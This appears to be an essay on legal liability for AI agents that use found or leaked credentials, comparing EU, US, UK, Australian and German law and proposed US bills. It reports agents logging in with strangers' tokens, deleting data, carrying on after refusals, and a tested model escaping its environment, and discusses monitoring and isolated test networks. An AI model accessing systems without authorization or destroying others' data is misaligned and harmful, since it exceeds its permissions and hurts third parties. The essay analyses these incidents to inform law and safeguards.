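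Suppose a woman keeps 20 years of family photographs in a cloud account and once pasted the password into a public forum. A hobbyist buys a coding agent and asks it to back up his files. The agent finds her password, logs in and deletes the photographs to make room. Although her only contract is with the cloud company, under the directive she can claim the value of the lost data from the agent's maker, including the cost of recovering it. A court may reduce her compensation because she published the password. An American court might first have to decide whether deleted files count as property.

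If the account had belonged to a design firm, the firm would have no claim under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. The drafters wanted to protect consumers and left losses between businesses to contracts, insurance and each country's ordinary law.

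Hugging Face has no claim under the directive. It is a company, its code and databases are professional, and the agents mostly copied data, which is neither destruction nor corruption. The internal research model that did most of the work was never on the market. The people whose tokens the agents used are natural persons, but they have no claim if an agent entered their private accounts without destroying anything, because a loss of privacy isn't enough by itself. A hacked European business has to rely on national law. In Germany it could sue for the violation of section 202a, but it would have to prove the intent that the criminal offense requires.

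### One published token, four legal systems

Suppose an agent finds a live token in a public pastebin, logs in to a stranger's storage account and copies the files. The table shows how the main offense in each legal system would apply.

| | Must the data be behind a barrier? | State of mind | How a company becomes liable | Can the hacked company sue under the same statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
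| United States (CFAA) | Probably, but the kind of barrier is unsettled | Intentional access | Through any employee acting for its benefit | Yes, with $5,000 of loss |
| United Kingdom | No | Intends access and knows it is unauthorized | Through people near the top | No |
| Australia | Yes, an access control system | Intends access and knows it is unauthorized | Through managers or corporate culture | No |
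| Germany | Yes, special protection | Intent, including accepting a real possibility | By a fine, if a manager offends or fails to supervise | Only through general civil law |

A human who used the token would have a weak case on permission in all four countries. Britain has the clearest rule because the only test is consent. Australia and Germany require a barrier to access, and the need for a token is one. The United States reaches the same result, but it is the least certain of the four. An American court could use *Modern Solution* as an example but would not be bound by it.

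The countries' laws differ more when nothing blocks access, as with the guest address on the Medicare portal. In France, a blogger found health agency documents through a Google search in 2012 because the agency had forgotten to close its server. The appeal court cleared him of fraudulent entry, since nothing had kept him out, but fined him €3,000 for staying in the system and copying the documents, because he had admitted seeing a login page while he looked around. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2015. The German offense would not cover him unless the documents were specially protected. The British offense could cover him if he knew that nobody had agreed to his access, and the Australian one probably would not, because the documents weren't restricted.

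An agent's log may contain the same evidence as that blogger's admission, because it can show that the model received a login page or a refusal and then carried on. None of these countries treats what the model received as a person's knowledge. The log becomes evidence against someone only when a person reads it and lets the agent continue.

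## Bills that would assign liability for agent break-ins

The CFAA requires someone to have intended the access, so an agent can break into a company's systems without any person having committed the crime. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does what would be a crime for a person. That is slightly overstated, because a negligence claim might succeed if an agent destroyed a stranger's data, but it is about right for an agent that only logs in and copies files. In the fall of 2026, members of Congress made three proposals that would make somebody liable for such a login.

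### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue agents. The bill would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, but did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

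Hawley had described the bill a little differently two days earlier, saying that AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The difference matters for an operator who has once seen his agent take a colleague's token and still lets it run without approvals. He has deployed it recklessly but may not have known that it would do so again. A freelancer who tells his agent to use any login it can find would be liable under either description. The man who asked for a report, and whose agent logged in with a former client's password, would not be liable under either.

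The developer rule would change much more. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and the leading labs test their models for hacking ability, so they would have difficulty denying that they knew about it. Nearly every case against them would depend on their safeguards. The rule would also apply when a criminal misuses a model. At Hawley's hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described a model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network, with more than 2,800 attempted credential attacks. The attacker is already guilty under the CFAA, but the developer probably isn't.

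Federal law rarely punishes negligence with prison. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a railroad supervisor in Alaska after a backhoe operator on his project hit an oil pipeline beside a river. Hanousek was off duty at home, but he got six months in prison because the Clean Water Act punishes ordinary negligence. 葉 reports that Murphy wants executives to face possible prison time for negligence too. A court might still hesitate to read an ambiguous hacking statute as allowing that.

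Much also depends on how the bill defines "operator" and "developer," its two kinds of defendant. OpenAI was both in July. Cursor could be the developer of its coding agent while Anthropic is the developer of the model inside it, and a victim would want to know whether she can sue both.

The bill would give enforcement powers to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general. State enforcement would be new, because only the Justice Department can now bring charges under the CFAA. States enforce a few federal laws through civil suits but almost never prosecute federal crimes, so their role would probably be civil. Victims can already sue under the CFAA, but its ban on suits over negligently designed software would block many claims about missing safeguards. Unless the bill changes that ban, its civil rule for developers would do little for the people whose accounts an agent entered.

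Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but Hawley's press release only announced it. As of early December, the bill did not appear to have moved any further. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passes, OpenAI could not be charged under it for the July intrusion, because the Constitution forbids punishing conduct that wasn't a crime when it happened.

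### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. Lawmakers circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill, and the CLAIM Act still appeared to be at that stage in early December.

Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It is meant to help outsiders sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A victim would not have to find a guilty employee or show that a precaution was missing. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, urged the senators at Hawley's hearing to adopt this kind of strict liability.

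How much the draft CLAIM Act would help a credential owner depends on what counts as harm. The design firm with the $40,000 cloud bill lost only money, and American courts usually refuse to award damages for purely financial loss between strangers. The firm would have a simple claim against the company that built the agent if the Act covers financial loss, but would gain very little if the Act leaves that rule in place.

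Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it was still a discussion draft on December 4. The draft would mainly create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would test advanced models and could block dangerous ones. One provision would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would cover an agent's login when a CFAA claim would fail for lack of intent. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so a law passed in spring 2027 would have little effect before fall 2028.

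### The four kinds of credential under each proposal

The table assumes that each login happened after the proposal became law.

| Login | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied: a vendor's agent uses its own login, meant for invoices, to read payroll records | Probably no change, because the access was authorized | Developer, if reading the records counts as harm | Developer, if the client counts as a third party |
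| Misplaced: an agent uses a former client's password from its user's files | Developer, if its safeguards were unreasonable | Developer, if the client can prove harm | Developer |
| Publicly exposed: OpenAI's agents use six strangers' Hugging Face tokens | OpenAI, if its safeguards were unreasonable | OpenAI, for whatever harm the owners can prove | OpenAI |
| Harvested: Claude Mythos 5 uses a security company's leaked credentials | Anthropic, if its safeguards were unreasonable | Anthropic | Anthropic |

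The developer's position changes in almost every row, but the operator's hardly changes, because only Hawley and Murphy's bill has a rule for operators and that rule requires some knowledge on their part. The changes for developers address a problem the Ninth Circuit created in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Under the court's reasoning, the only possible defendant under the CFAA could be a customer who never saw the password. None of the three proposals seems to require proof that the developer accessed the computer.

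The PocketOS deletion would still be a hard case under these bills. PocketOS was Cursor's customer and the agent used PocketOS's own token, so there was probably no hacking, and PocketOS isn't clearly a third party. The car-rental businesses whose records disappeared are third parties, so they might have a better claim than PocketOS under the CLAIM Act or the SAFE AI Act.

### What the bills leave open about authorization

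The published descriptions of the three proposals do not suggest that any of them contains a new definition of authorization. That hardly matters for a harvested key, because nobody involved had permission to use it. But in the payroll example, the developer's liability under Hawley and Murphy's bill would still depend on whether *Van Buren* protects someone who uses a valid login for the wrong purpose, and on whether a written limit alone can make access unauthorized.

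The bill would also make that question more important. Amazon could argue that a shopping agent is hacking if it enters the store after Amazon has clearly refused it, and that a developer who built it to do so has no reasonable safeguards. Perplexity's best argument, that it never accessed Amazon's computers, might no longer help. If so, the judges would have to address the conflict between a customer who allows the agent and a platform that refuses it, which they avoided in August.

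Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a similar name but does deal with permission. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. To promote competition, the bill would let agents "openly and securely access" a range of online platforms for their users, and agents would owe those users a duty of loyalty (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Such a rule could settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, but it could not justify logging in with a stranger's token, because the stranger isn't the agent's user.

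### Why making developers pay might prevent break-ins

At the September hearing, senators from both parties argued that liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The earlier example of a lab running a hacking test illustrates the argument. The lab could watch its agents' network traffic for $60,000, while an escape would do $2 million of damage to other people.

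Suppose the chance of an escape is 10%, so the expected damage is $200,000. If no victim can win a lawsuit, the lab saves $60,000 by not monitoring the agent, and outsiders bear the risk. A liability rule based on reasonable safeguards, like Hawley and Murphy's, makes monitoring cheaper for the lab than not monitoring.

Suppose instead that the chance is 1%, so the expected damage is $20,000. Under a reasonableness rule, the lab may skip the watch, and the victims of a rare escape get nothing. Under the CLAIM Act, the lab would also skip the watch, but it would pay the $2 million if its agents got out. A lab that ran 20 such tests a year would then expect to pay $400,000 a year. If an isolated test network costing $150,000 a year halved the risk, the lab would save $50,000 a year overall. Under a reasonableness rule, the lab has less reason to look for that solution, because a plaintiff would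 have to think of the network and then prove that leaving it out was careless.

The Trump administration accepts the general argument for liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." But he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). That view is hard to reconcile with current law. If a stranger whose files an agent copied can't win under the CFAA or in negligence, existing law doesn't make the creator liable to that person, and Bessent's reasoning supports a bill like Trahan's.

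Liability can change an agent's behavior only if the developer is able to change it. Attacks dropped when OpenAI reran its test with its customers' settings, which is some evidence that a developer can change this behavior.

### Objections and replies

Congress could meet Leonard Bailey's objection that computer crime laws should be neutral about technology by punishing anybody who recklessly lets software into other people's computers. But such a law would also cover a badly written web crawler or a backup script that keeps trying an old password. As Johnson notes, security researchers spent years complaining that the CFAA was too broad. A crime limited to AI agents would expose fewer programmers to prosecution, though it would lead to arguments about when a script that consults a model becomes an agent. For criminal penalties, the narrower law seems better despite that problem. Neutral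 wording makes more sense for compensation, because it shouldn't matter to the victim what kind of software deleted her files.

The next complaint is that nobody knows what "reasonable safeguards" are. In negligence law, judges and juries have always decided what is reasonable case by case. That is less acceptable when the penalty is prison, since people are entitled to know in advance what is criminal. One solution is to write the standards separately. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have a bill that would create security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). A court could treat a developer that met such standards as having acted reasonably. For found credentials, the list could be short, starting with a requirement that an agent stop and ask before using a login nobody gave it.

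Security testing is a harder problem, because a lab that wants to measure how well a model can hack has to disable the training and filters that make it refuse. A lawyer might see that as abandoning the safeguards and advise against the test, which would leave people knowing less about dangerous models. But safeguards can also sit outside the model. An isolated network and a person watching the logs would protect third parties without distorting the measurement, and Congress could expressly recognize them as safeguards.

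Several Republicans at Hawley's hearing worried more about slowing American companies. Senator Joni Ernst said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Strict liability would threaten small developers most, because one $2 million claim could close a five-person company even if it had taken every sensible precaution. Insurance would help if insurers were willing to price a risk with so little history.

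A law that made the lab pay could still leave a small customer paying instead, because terms like Google's require customers to cover Google's losses when their agents harm outsiders. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. It would also treat the developer as the model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. A clause like the one on contracts would help small firms more than an exemption would, since an exemption would leave their victims with nothing.

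The proposals also appear to impose no new duties on people who leave working keys in public, or on platforms that keep accepting those keys. LawAI, a legal research institute, told senators in an earlier debate that liability for AI could "penalize the wrong actors", and a lab that has to pay for a break-in with a key its owner ignored for three years will see itself as an example. State courts can already reduce the owner's compensation for her carelessness, and could keep doing so if Congress leaves that rule alone. Starting with developers is also practical, because millions of owners leak keys while a handful of labs train most of the models. A lab that teaches its agents not to try strangers' keys protects all of those owners from its agents. The case for leaving platforms out is weaker, because a platform can recognize its own leaked tokens at little expense, and Congress could require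 it to act on reports of them.

### A duty to build agents that obey the law

Liability rules take effect after somebody has suffered a loss, whereas *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users want them. It also argues that the law should give agents duties without treating them as legal persons. A court could then ask whether the agent itself had broken a rule. The four writers think this matters most where agents exercise government power, because officials who refuse unlawful orders have long protected against tyranny.

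Applying the idea to found credentials would turn Ohm's comparison into a test under which an agent must not use a token if an employee would commit a crime by using it. An agent that followed this rule would not have used the six Hugging Face tokens or the pastebin login. A regulator could check the behavior before release, without waiting for a victim to sue, by leaving tokens in a test environment and counting how often the agent tried them.

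The duty also has weaknesses. An agent can't follow the law more precisely than the courts have stated it, so if an agent with an invoice login opened the payroll records, it would be unclear whether that was a crime or only a breach of contract. The agent could ask first, as a sensible contractor would. Refusing in every doubtful case would be worse, because an agent that treated each website's terms as criminal law would give platforms the control over users' tools that the Ninth Circuit declined to give Amazon.

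The more serious weakness is that an agent willing to obey the law may not realize the law applies if it believes the company it is attacking is simulated. Claude Mythos 5 seldom recognized during its run that the security company's systems were real. The duty would also need to require an agent that is unsure whether a system is real to treat it as somebody's property.
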